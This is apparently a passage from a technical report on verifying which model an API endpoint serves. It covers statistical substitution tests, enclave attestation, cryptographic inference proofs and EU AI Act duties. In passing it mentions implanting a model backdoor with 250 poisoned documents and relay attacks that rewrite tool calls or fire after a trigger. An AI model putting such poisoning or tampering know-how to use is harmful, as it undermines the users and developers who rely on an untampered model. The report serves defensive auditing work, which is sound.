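*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test called knowledge-boundary fingerprinting. One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical. GPT-5.4 answered 126°C, and the test accepts any answer within 3 degrees of that.

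To prepare an audit, the auditor prompts the reference model for obscure numerical facts, turns them into questions and keeps the questions that the model answers consistently under different settings. The auditor can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. The auditor then runs the questions again to measure how often the reference model's answers differ from its recorded ones.

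Suppose the reference changes its answer to 5 of 317 questions, or 1.6%, which is about what GPT-5.4 did. The true rate could be higher than in this one run, so KBF uses the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.1%. At that rate, an honest endpoint would produce 19 or more mismatches by chance about 6% of the time, and 20 or more about 4% of the time. At the 5% level, the suspect fails if it gives 20 or more.

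KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints, but with so few tests, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). In September 2026, Fang and colleagues ran 28 more tests of honest endpoints with new questions and again had no false alarms. If all 44 tests were independent, the upper limit falls to about 7%.

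Fang and colleagues also compared KBF with older methods under six combinations of instructions, temperature and added documents. KBF detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 tests of an honest endpoint. Model Equality Testing also detected all 60, but it flagged the honest endpoint in 29 of the 30 tests, probably because it compared the answers with ones collected under different settings. Fang and colleagues ran the older methods themselves, so another team might get somewhat better results from those methods.

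KBF is less sensitive to partial substitution. In simulations with two rounds of questions, a budget model had to handle 15 to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models, before KBF detected the substitution 95% of the time. When the substitute was similar in quality to the real model, it had to handle 22 to 55%.

It also didn't flag any of nine endpoints that served quantised versions of the right model. This suits an auditor looking only for a different model, but a customer who has paid for full precision would need another test.

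Fang and colleagues audited 42 endpoints on 11 relay platforms and flagged 12, ten of which were sold as Claude models. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The lower-priced version failed the audit on five of these platforms, and the higher-priced version failed on one. That pattern is suspicious, but Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would need independent evidence.

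### Counting strange answers

With open weights, an auditor can calculate how surprising each answer would be to the advertised model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use this to look for a few odd answers among many genuine ones. For each token, they take its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) and subtract the average surprisal the model would expect at that point. They add up these differences to get S, add up the expected variances to get V, and score the whole answer as:

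z = S / √V

A typical answer scores close to 0, and a score above 3 is rare. But an honest host can also raise the scores by using a higher temperature, which makes every answer more surprising. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores center on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. This removes most of a shift that affects every answer but leaves a minority of odd answers visible.

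To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings. For each combination, the auditor finds the number of odd answers that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the largest of these numbers, and an endpoint fails only if its number of odd answers exceeds it.

Mei and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with short and longer answers. Each audit used 200 requests, and the power figures below are for audits in which the main substitute handled 10% of them.

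| Model and answer length | Odd answers allowed | Highest false-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 0.069 | 1.00 |

The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. With the other substitutes included, the audit's power (its chance of detecting a substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and needed two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

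In the three weak settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model. Power, the chance of detecting the substitution, was 0.33 and 0.42 in two of them and zero in the third. Even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model, power in the third setting was only 0.07. Doubling the number of requests raised power from 0.33 to 0.62 in one setting but did not improve it in the third.

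After the researchers calibrated adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to tolerate the same honest variation, neither test had any power to detect the main substitutes in the short-answer settings. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, Model Equality Testing flagged nearly every honest endpoint. An auditor who uses it therefore has to choose between many false alarms and very little power to detect partial substitution.

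API-TAIL's power figures come from simulated cheating, in which the researchers mixed real answers from substitute models with genuine answers generated on their own machines. The false-alarm figures are better evidence of how the test would work in practice, because they come from real commercial endpoints.

### How many alarms are true?

A customer whose test raises an alarm needs to know the chance that the endpoint is really running a different model. That chance depends on how common substitution is, as well as on the test.

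Suppose 5% of endpoints run a different model from the one advertised, and a test catches 69% of them but also wrongly flags 6.9% of honest endpoints. Out of 1,000 endpoints, 50 are dishonest, and the test flags 34.5 of them on average. It also flags about 65.6 of the 950 honest ones. Only about 34% of the alarms are true, so an auditor who named every flagged company would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them.

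The test flags a dishonest endpoint ten times as often as an honest one, so an alarm multiplies the odds of substitution by ten. The odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 10 to 19. A second alarm raises them to 100 to 19, or 84%, if the two audits are independent. Requiring more than one alarm has these effects:

| Rule for failing an endpoint | Dishonest endpoints caught | Honest endpoints failed | Alarms that are true |
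|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, one alarm | 69% | 6.9% | 34% |
| Two audits, both alarms | 48% | 0.5% | 84% |
| Three audits, at least two alarms | 77% | 1.4% | 75% |
| Three audits, all alarms | 33% | 0.03% | 98% |

A good rule for most customers is to treat an endpoint as dishonest only if at least two of three audits raise an alarm. This catches more dishonest endpoints than a single audit and wrongly flags far fewer honest ones. Repeating an audit until it raises an alarm increases the risk of flagging an honest endpoint. With monthly audits, 58% of honest endpoints would have at least one alarm within a year.

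The example deliberately understates how reliable API-TAIL's alarms are, because it combines the highest false-alarm rate from one setting with the power from another. For long Qwen answers, the power was 0.69 and the false-alarm rate was at most 0.002, so about 95% of alarms would be true. For long Gemma answers, the false-alarm rate of 0.069 came from a single endpoint, and the average over the nine honest endpoints was about 0.009.

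The starting assumption matters just as much. If half of the endpoints in part of the market substitute another model, which is plausible for shadow APIs given the audit described earlier, a single alarm in the harsh example would be right 91% of the time. A pass lowers the probability of substitution from 5% to 1.7%, so it doesn't completely clear an endpoint.

### Honest endpoints that keep failing

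Repeating an audit reduces false alarms that happen by chance, but not those caused by a lasting difference in how an honest host runs the model. One Qwen host disclosed that it added its own system prompt. API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones, so three audits would probably have produced three alarms.

Calibration also has to cover the settings that hosts actually use. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition penalties and similar settings, the false-alarm rate on short answers from the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%.

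Long conversations can also cause the test to flag genuine models. Tian asked genuine models to make random choices late in a conversation and compared the results with choices from fresh conversations. The Gemma model that had favoured 3 now chose 7 in 77% of cases. The test flagged Gemma in every long session and Claude Sonnet in 28% of them.

Model Equality Testing did no better when its reference answers came from fresh conversations. In Tian's tests, it wrongly rejected each of nine genuine models in 55 to 100% of repetitions.

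Tian sends the same conversation to the official model several times and ranks the suspect reply among the official ones. When the official replies were collected at about the same time as the suspect one, the false-alarm rate on two closed models was 5.6%. An audit of four replies needed 16 calls to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet.

An auditor should therefore use the same instructions, settings and conversation for both endpoints. If the suspect endpoint still fails the test, the auditor should ask the host about system prompts, precision and penalties before accusing it of substituting another model. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether a different model or something else in the serving stack caused the difference.

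### What the tests need and what they miss

Every test needs a trustworthy reference, and this rules out some methods for some customers.

| Test | Reference | Sent to the suspect per audit | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choices (Miao and colleagues) | Trusted API | 250 requests | $0.003 to $0.048 |
| Model Equality Testing | Trusted API or open weights | 200 to 250 requests | Under $1 |
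| Rank-based test | Local copy of the model | 100 requests | Not given |
| KBF | Trusted API | About 100 to 700 questions, in groups of up to ten | Up to $0.67, after preparation |
| API-TAIL | Local copy of the model | 200 requests | Under $0.16, plus processor time |

A student who uses a shadow API because the developer blocks access from their country can't easily get a reference for a closed model. Someone with access could prepare KBF questions and share the recorded answers. Preparing the questions for six leading models cost $7.07 in total.

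The reference model can also be accessed less directly than it appears. Fang and colleagues accessed theirs through OpenRouter, a relay, and fixed the upstream provider. For Claude Opus 4.6 that provider was Amazon Bedrock, so the comparison assumed that both OpenRouter and Amazon were serving the model correctly.

References also go out of date. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 reference endpoints on September 10, 2026, about six months after recording their answers, ten were still consistent. The eleventh, GLM-5, disagreed with its recorded answers 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. An auditor using the old answers could have accused an honest reseller of substitution because the official service had changed. It is safer to retest the reference on the same day as the suspect endpoint.

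Results apply only to the period of the test. The repeat tests of relays showed that an endpoint can gain or lose a flag within weeks. A test run today can't settle a dispute about an answer from last month unless the customer saved enough answers at the time and can still find a matching reference. A provider may also treat test traffic differently from ordinary traffic, so a pass is weaker evidence about the customer's own requests than about the test questions.

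## Can hardware or cryptography prove which weights produced an answer?

Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can each tie a particular answer to a particular set of weights, whereas a statistical test describes how an endpoint behaves over a few hundred questions. Amazon Bedrock customers can't yet get either kind of proof. Secure hardware adds little delay, but the customer has to trust its manufacturer. Cryptographic proofs don't require that trust, but as of late 2026 they take roughly 40 to 95 times as much computation as generating the answer.

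### From the chip to the answer

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it. Someone with full control of the operating system still can't read the enclave's memory or change its program. Cai and colleagues, who judged tests of output text unreliable, proposed running models inside such environments. Proving which weights produced an answer takes four steps:

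1. The hardware hashes the program as it loads it into the enclave. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The program hashes the model files and compares the result with an expected value, such as the manifest hash, before it answers anything.
3. The hardware signs an attestation document. It contains the measurement and some values that the program supplies, including the weights hash, a public key and a nonce (a random value from the customer).
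4. The program uses the matching private key, which never leaves the enclave, to secure the customer's connection or sign the answer.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes a design that uses a general-purpose enclave program to load many different models. The program's measurement is the same whichever weights it loads, so an attestation that covered only the program would be equally valid for a much cheaper model.

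| Step | What the customer must check | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The measurement matches one that the customer or an auditor has reproduced from published source code | A real enclave runs a program that alters answers |
| Weights | The program hashes every model file, and the hash is the developer's | A trustworthy program serves the wrong model |
| Signature | It traces back to the hardware maker's key, debugging is off, and the nonce is the one just sent | The operator forges or reuses a document, or alters the program while it runs |
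| Answer | The key securing the connection or signature is the one in the document | The operator shows a real enclave's document while another machine answers |

Software can make most of these checks automatically, but someone still has to read the source code. They also have to compile it to check that the program in the enclave matches the published code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program.

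### Why the weights hash needs a reference

Suppose every check succeeds and the attestation document lists a weights hash beginning 7be1. The customer now knows that the enclave loaded one particular set of files, but not whether those files are Claude, Llama or a model from an unknown developer.

With open weights, the customer can look up the developer's signed manifest or hash the public files. With closed weights, the developer has to sign a statement that links the hash to the model ID. The platform could also put a salted commitment in the document and let an auditor confirm which model it stands for. For a quantised copy, the customer also needs the signed record that links it to the original.

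### What AWS lets customers verify

In September 2025, AWS introduced instance attestation for EC2, its service for renting virtual machines (AWS, 2025). A customer builds a machine image and gets a reference measurement covering everything in it. A security component called NitroTPM then reports the measurement of the running machine, and the customer compares the two. Attestation also works on machines with GPUs and other AI chips. The customer can set AWS's key service to release a decryption key only to machines whose measurement matches.

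A company that rents its own machines can therefore verify the weights it runs, if the machine image contains either the weights or a program that hashes them on loading. Its customers could check too. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, an owner can prove to a third party that a machine is isolated and that the owner's staff can't enter it. A company that hosts open models could publish its image and let customers compare the image's measurements with those of the running machine. AWS describes these features as building blocks, so the company would have to build this check itself.

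AWS doesn't offer Bedrock customers the Mantle engine's signed measurements, so they have to rely on AWS's word. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* makes clear that both of Bedrock's endpoints run on Mantle, so Mantle's design covers Claude Fable 5.2, which customers reach through bedrock-runtime.

AWS (2026) lists some outside evidence about the underlying Nitro hardware: a 2023 review of its security claims by the consultancy NCC Group and a 2026 formally verified system for isolating virtual machines. This is good reason to believe the isolation works, but it doesn't show which model files AWS loads.

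AWS could send Anthropic an attestation document, including a hash of the weights, from each server that loads Claude. The document contains no customer text, so this wouldn't reveal any prompts, and Anthropic could use the hashes to spot an outdated copy in one Region.

### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

The confidential inference design gives the developer this kind of check. It assumes that the developer, the cloud provider and the customer don't trust one another. The developer encrypts the weights before handing them over and keeps the key in a separate key service. When an enclave starts, it sends the service an attestation document containing a temporary public key. The service checks the measurement and encrypts the weights key so that only this enclave can use it.

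The developer can therefore confirm that an approved program is loading its model, and the log of key releases shows when. If the encryption also detects tampering, as the common AES-GCM method does, altered weights won't load.

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine or inside an enclave, although both are harder to build well.

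Customers get a weaker check. The design optionally lets them confirm that the enclave runs the audited program, but it doesn't give them a hash of the weights, so they would have to trust the developer to supply the right model. This is only a reference design, so its publication doesn't mean that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

Large models also need AI accelerators such as GPUs, which an enclave on the main processor doesn't automatically protect. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode for this. A chip with such a mode receives encrypted data, decrypts it only in its own memory, turns off debugging and signs its own attestation. Other systems attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's enclave, but the data then travels between them unencrypted. The design also doesn't cover the links between accelerators, which is a significant gap because the largest models run on many chips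 at once.

Confidential mode alone doesn't show an outside customer which weights a GPU holds, so the program that loads the weights still has to hash them.

Some services already let customers check the whole serving stack before sending a prompt, according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. They publish their programs in a public log or make their builds reproducible. Customers can use only the models that these services host.

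### AEGIS, a relay inside an enclave

A relay can run inside an enclave even when the model doesn't. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a system called AEGIS, in which only the code that handles requests and answers runs in the enclave. The relay's operator still handles accounts and billing on an ordinary machine. A small program on the customer's computer checks the enclave's attestation and sends nothing until the check passes.

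The enclave forwards every request and answer unchanged. The operator can choose from a list of providers but can't add an address, because the list is part of the measured program. In the researchers' tests, four attacks that succeeded against an ordinary relay failed against AEGIS: rewriting tool calls, swapping software packages, attacking only after a trigger, and stealing secrets.

AEGIS also prevents the simplest kind of model substitution. When the researchers changed the model name in the operator's records, the name in the customer's request still reached the provider unchanged.

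AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code took 3.7 milliseconds outside an enclave, so the enclave added 2.0 milliseconds. The total delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB request. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. A typical model call takes about a second, so few customers would notice the delay.

The enclave's relay code is only 851 lines long, which makes an audit realistic. The researchers planted ten faults in it and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. That is encouraging, but a backdoor hidden by a clever author is harder to find than a planted fault.

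AEGIS can't verify the model upstream, because it assumes that the provider is honest. If the provider secretly ran a smaller model, AEGIS would deliver that model's answer intact. The operator also keeps the usage records, so it could still pad the bill. It can see the size and timing of messages too, and an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from these.

If the provider also ran its model in an enclave, AEGIS could require an attestation before forwarding anything. The researchers leave this for future work.

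### Proving the computation itself

Cryptographic proofs of inference don't need special hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, then supplies a proof with each answer that the committed weights produced it from the user's prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

It is often possible to check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose a server multiplies a matrix of weights W by a matrix of inputs X and claims that the result is Y. The checker picks a random row of numbers r and tests whether:

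rY = (rW)X

If the matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying them in full takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. A wrong Y passes only if the random numbers cancel out the error. This check requires W itself, but proof systems use more elaborate random checks that work with the commitment instead.

Early systems were slow. *DiFR* reports that zkLLM, from 2024, took 986 seconds to prepare the commitment and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster.

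The first is FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open-source software and introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The second is Sable, which Solberg describes and compares with FlashProve in *Sable* (2026). Solberg works for a company with a competing system but acknowledges where FlashProve does better.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
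| Text covered | Windows of 1,024 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | About 18.8 MB per request | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead figure for FlashProve comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Each system ran on a single GPU, but the GPU models differed, so the speeds aren't directly comparable.

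Maverick is by far the largest model here, but it uses only 16.15 billion of its parameters for each token, which keeps the computation manageable. At the reported speed, a full batch of 24 windows takes about three minutes and 40 seconds, so a customer would have to read the answer first and check the proof later.

FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the most probable one after the window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard, and it doesn't detect when a provider has cut the reply short. Sable proves every token, the point where the model stopped, and the random choices made in generating the reply.

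The figures for both systems come from their own developers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes an outside test of another prover, which ran at 57.1 tokens per minute on a model with 0.27 billion parameters, or 89% of the reported speed.

Both systems also require changes to the model. Ordinary inference rounds differently on different machines, but a proof needs arithmetic with exactly one right result. The provider therefore has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and serve that version to its customers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The effect on usefulness seems smaller, since the converted versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

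### Proving part of the computation

A provider can save time by proving only some steps, chosen at random. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide the computation into chunks. The server commits to all the values passed between chunks before it learns which chunks it must prove. On Llama-2-70B, it proved five of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds. Anyone could check the proof in 46.3 seconds without having the weights.

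Two of the five chunks are always the first and last, and the other three are chosen at random. If one of the remaining 161 chunks is false, the chance of selecting it is 3 in 161, or 1.9%. An auditor would need 160 separate audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of finding it.

That is the worst case, in which only one chunk is false. A cost-cutting host would falsify many more, because a single false chunk saves very little computing. If half of the 161 chunks were false, one audit would select at least one of them about 87% of the time. Replacing the whole model would make nearly all of them false. The worst case matters more to a customer worried about a targeted attack.

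The auditor or a public source of randomness must determine which chunks the server has to prove, and only after the server has committed. If the server's own commitment determines the selection, a cheating server can keep changing the commitment until the false chunk isn't selected. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small model.

Lim and Yong also point out that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name", so someone still has to vouch that those weights belong to the named model, as with a TEE.

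### Checking internal values or repeating the work

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter method that spot-checks the model's internal values. The server commits to every value it calculated while producing an answer. The client picks one output value and asks for the values that fed into it. It recalculates the output from these and the committed weights, then repeats the check on one of those inputs, continuing back to the prompt.

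Following a whole path works better than checking isolated values. The researchers found that differences between models tend to show up only in later layers, so checking an early layer alone would often miss them.

The server's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. But the method is designed to detect models that behave very differently from the right one, so it may miss an 8-bit copy of the model or its previous release, which were also hard for text-based tests to detect. The opened values also reveal information about the model, so developers of closed models are unlikely to accept the method in its current form.

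*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes another compromise for services that already compute on hidden data to protect privacy. Its method was about 15 times as fast as the leading zero-knowledge method on one pass of Llama-2-7B, but offers weaker guarantees.

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a sample of prompts and compare the answers. For a closed model, that auditor is usually the developer. Anthropic, for example, could send test prompts to Bedrock and compare the answers with those from its own servers. The auditor has to allow for rounding differences, so the check may miss a lightly quantised model.

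If two servers run the same model and give different answers, a referee can settle the dispute by checking one step of the calculation instead of rerunning all of it. To find that step, the referee asks both servers for their results halfway through, which shows whether they had already diverged, and keeps halving the range until it reaches the first step where they differ. This takes about 20 rounds for a calculation with a million steps. The method works only if at least one server is honest and both would get exactly the same numbers when running correctly.

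### Can customers trust the hardware?

An enclave's guarantees fail if someone breaks the hardware's security. In 2018, researchers used a processor flaw called Foreshadow to extract keys from Intel's SGX enclaves. An attacker with a stolen signing key could forge attestations for any program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list attacks that infer secrets from a processor's activity and attacks by people with physical access to the machine.

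Such an attack on a TEE probably costs too much for a reseller who only wants to save a few cents on one request, but a single stolen key could be used to fake the proof for every later answer. Physical control therefore matters, because a host that owns its machines has unlimited time to tamper with the chips, which a small host renting machines from AWS can't easily do.

Makers can fix many flaws with updates, but an operator could still deliberately run an old version with a known weakness and present a genuine attestation for it. Customers therefore need a list of acceptable measurements that is updated to remove versions found to be vulnerable.

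Customers also have to trust the company whose key signs the attestation, which for Nitro is AWS. A Nitro attestation therefore protects well against a dishonest relay that rents from AWS, but much less against AWS itself. For Bedrock, an attestation from a separate chip maker would help more, because AWS couldn't forge it alone.

Rounding is less of a problem for TEEs than for the other methods. The hardware attests to the program and its input files, so nobody has to compare answers from different machines.

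### Secrecy and cost

Developers of closed models can use TEEs or zero-knowledge proofs without publishing their weights. Sable isn't suitable for these developers, because someone could reconstruct the weights from about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

Proving every answer would be too expensive for most services, but a provider could prove a random sample. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as an answer, proving one request in 1,000 adds 5% to the total computation. If the provider secretly uses another model for a tenth of its requests, the chance that 100 random audits all miss the substitution is about 0.003%, as long as each proof covers the complete answer. Tests of the output text are far worse at detecting partial substitution.

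The provider would have to serve the whole-number version of the model to everyone, since it wouldn't know in advance which answers it would have to prove. The auditor would also have to count a refusal to prove an answer as a failure, because a dishonest provider could otherwise prove only the answers that came from the promised model.

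## What do laws, standards and contracts require of platforms?

Few platforms are likely to pay for proofs of which model they ran unless a law or a customer demands them. The EU's AI Act requires many developers to document their models, but customers don't automatically get evidence that a model is authentic. The Act also rarely holds a platform responsible for someone else's model that it hosts. Industry guidance on hashes and signatures is voluntary, so customers who want evidence of a model's version mostly have to ask for it in their contracts.

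### The hash that customers don't receive

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models that clouds sell. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose open models many hosts run, aren't on the list. The Act still applies to them, but they have to show compliance another way.

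*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that signatories can fill in for each model. Under "Model authenticity", developers have to give evidence of where the model came from and that it is genuine, but only "where available". The form's examples of this evidence are "a secure hash if binaries are distributed" and the URL endpoint of a service.

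The form also specifies who may see each entry. Downstream providers are companies that build the model into their own AI systems.

| Entry | EU's AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and list of public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier models it was built from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software needed to run it | No | No | Yes |

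The fillable version, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, assigns the authenticity entry to the same recipients. A company that builds medical software on a resold model therefore learns the model's name but not its hash. The authorities receive the hash only if the AI Office requests it, states a legal basis and shows that it strictly needs it. Everyone who receives the hash must keep it confidential.

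A hosted model's URL is weak evidence of which weights are running, because a secure connection to the right address shows only whose server answered. On Amazon Bedrock, the address belongs to AWS, not the model's developer.

Downstream providers can ask for more information. Signatories have to reply within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the provider needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own legal duties. A hash doesn't describe what a model can do, so a provider requesting one would probably have to rely on its legal duties. The developer could also object that the hash is a trade secret. But Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation, and the chapter doesn't stop a developer from sharing a hash it has already recorded.

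Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also protect the documentation's "integrity", but this requirement doesn't cover the model's weights. Neither commitment requires a platform to record which version of the model ran on which server.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Models whose licences ban commercial use, or require extra permission above a certain number of users, don't qualify. The exemption does little harm to integrity, because anyone can hash public weights.

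### When does a platform become the provider?

The Act's duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer that uploads a model to another company's repository is still the provider. By the same reasoning, Anthropic is the provider of Claude on Bedrock, although AWS runs it.

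A platform that changes a model can become the provider of the changed version, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the change used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

Fine-tuning rarely comes close to this threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a platform fine-tuning a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 5 trillion more to reach it. A customer's dataset of 100 million tokens is one fifty-thousandth of that.

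Platforms often don't know how much computation the developer used. If they can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other models.

The guidelines mention quantisation only as something a developer may do to its own model. The quantised version then legally counts as the same model, even though its files have different hashes. A platform that quantises another company's model or edits its chat template normally uses far less computation than the threshold, so it almost certainly doesn't become the provider.

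| What the platform does | Likely provider of the result | What the Act asks of the platform as a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts the model unchanged | Developer | Nothing |
| Quantises it or fine-tunes it lightly | Developer | Nothing |
| Retrains it beyond the threshold | Platform | Document the changes and new training data; have a copyright policy for that data; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
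| Does the same to a model with systemic risk | Platform | All of the above; notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect the model's security |

The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies excessive paperwork, but it is a poor test of whether a change has compromised a model's integrity. The poisoning experiments described earlier implanted a backdoor with 250 documents. A platform employee who did something similar during fine-tuning could dangerously change the model's behaviour while using far less than a third of its original training compute.

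It can also be unclear who modified a model. The European Commission suggests in its guidelines that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, control over the weights may help decide whether the developer or the customer modified it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has also said it was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain.

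The Act comes closest to requiring model integrity on a platform in its security rules for models with systemic risk. The provider has to protect the model and, where appropriate, its physical infrastructure throughout the model's life, including while customers use it. If Claude falls in this category, Anthropic has that duty on Bedrock too, but because AWS controls the machines, Anthropic would presumably have to meet the duty through its contract with AWS.

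### The dates as of December 2026

Model providers' duties are already in force, but a July 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, gives the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
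| August 2, 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas of use |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems covered by existing EU product law |

The European Commission can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the Commission describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", so a developer that leaves the hash off its form is more likely to get questions than a fine.

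Resale also splits supervision between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Under the Omnibus text from the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. If another company built the system, a national authority usually supervises it. To check the model's hash, that authority has to go through the AI Office, which then asks the developer. The platform that served the model isn't part of this exchange.

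The delay gives companies a new reason to keep version records. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that high-risk systems on the market before the new dates can largely avoid the rules as long as their design doesn't change significantly. Suppose a company starts selling a recruitment system in June 2027, and in 2028 its platform moves the alias the system uses to a new model. Whether that is a significant change depends on the case, but the company can't argue either way without knowing which version it used and when.

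### Voluntary guidance

Industry guidance is more specific than the Act about hashes and signatures, but nobody has to follow it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends starting well before the developer delivers the model. The developer should:

- keep a manifest of the training data, with the source, exact version and hash of each part and any processing applied to it;
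- record the proportions in which it mixed the data in a way that reveals tampering;
- sign each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model during training, and verify it before the next stage;
- fix the version of every piece of software it uses and verify its hash;
- limit access to stored models and keep logs that reveal tampering.

These records would help developers trace poisoned training data, which delivery checks can't do. If someone discovers a poisoned web page, the developer can look up whether it was in the training data and which models used it. The records wouldn't show that the rest of the data was harmless.

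The coalition also warns that an attacker who controls a filter could turn it off for chosen users or questions while everyone else sees normal behaviour. A platform that guards its weights carefully but lets many employees edit its filters is still exposed to this attack.

C2PA, which sets standards for signed records of where digital media came from, has extended its approach to models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a single manifest that refers to each of a model's files, much like the OpenSSF format. The manifest is meant for people downstream, such as a company building a system on the model, whereas the EU form is not. The guidance also allows the signed record of an AI system's output to list the model as an ingredient, so the record would identify the model used.

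The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to check for controls on model access and "update integrity", and to verify that the company assesses where its data came from. These instructions are broad enough for a weak control to pass, so a customer who receives an audit report should ask whether the auditor compared any hashes.

### What a contract covers depends on the operator

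AWS bills customers for Claude Platform on AWS, but customers who assume this makes AWS responsible for everything may lack compliance coverage they expected. The AWS coverage that doesn't extend to this service includes SOC reports, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls, and eligibility under HIPAA, the US law on health data.

A hospital that has already approved AWS as a supplier can rely on that approval when it assesses Bedrock. If it switches to Claude Platform on AWS, it needs evidence from Anthropic, which operates that service. A US agency that relies on AWS for FedRAMP High, a government security authorisation, would have to stay with Bedrock.

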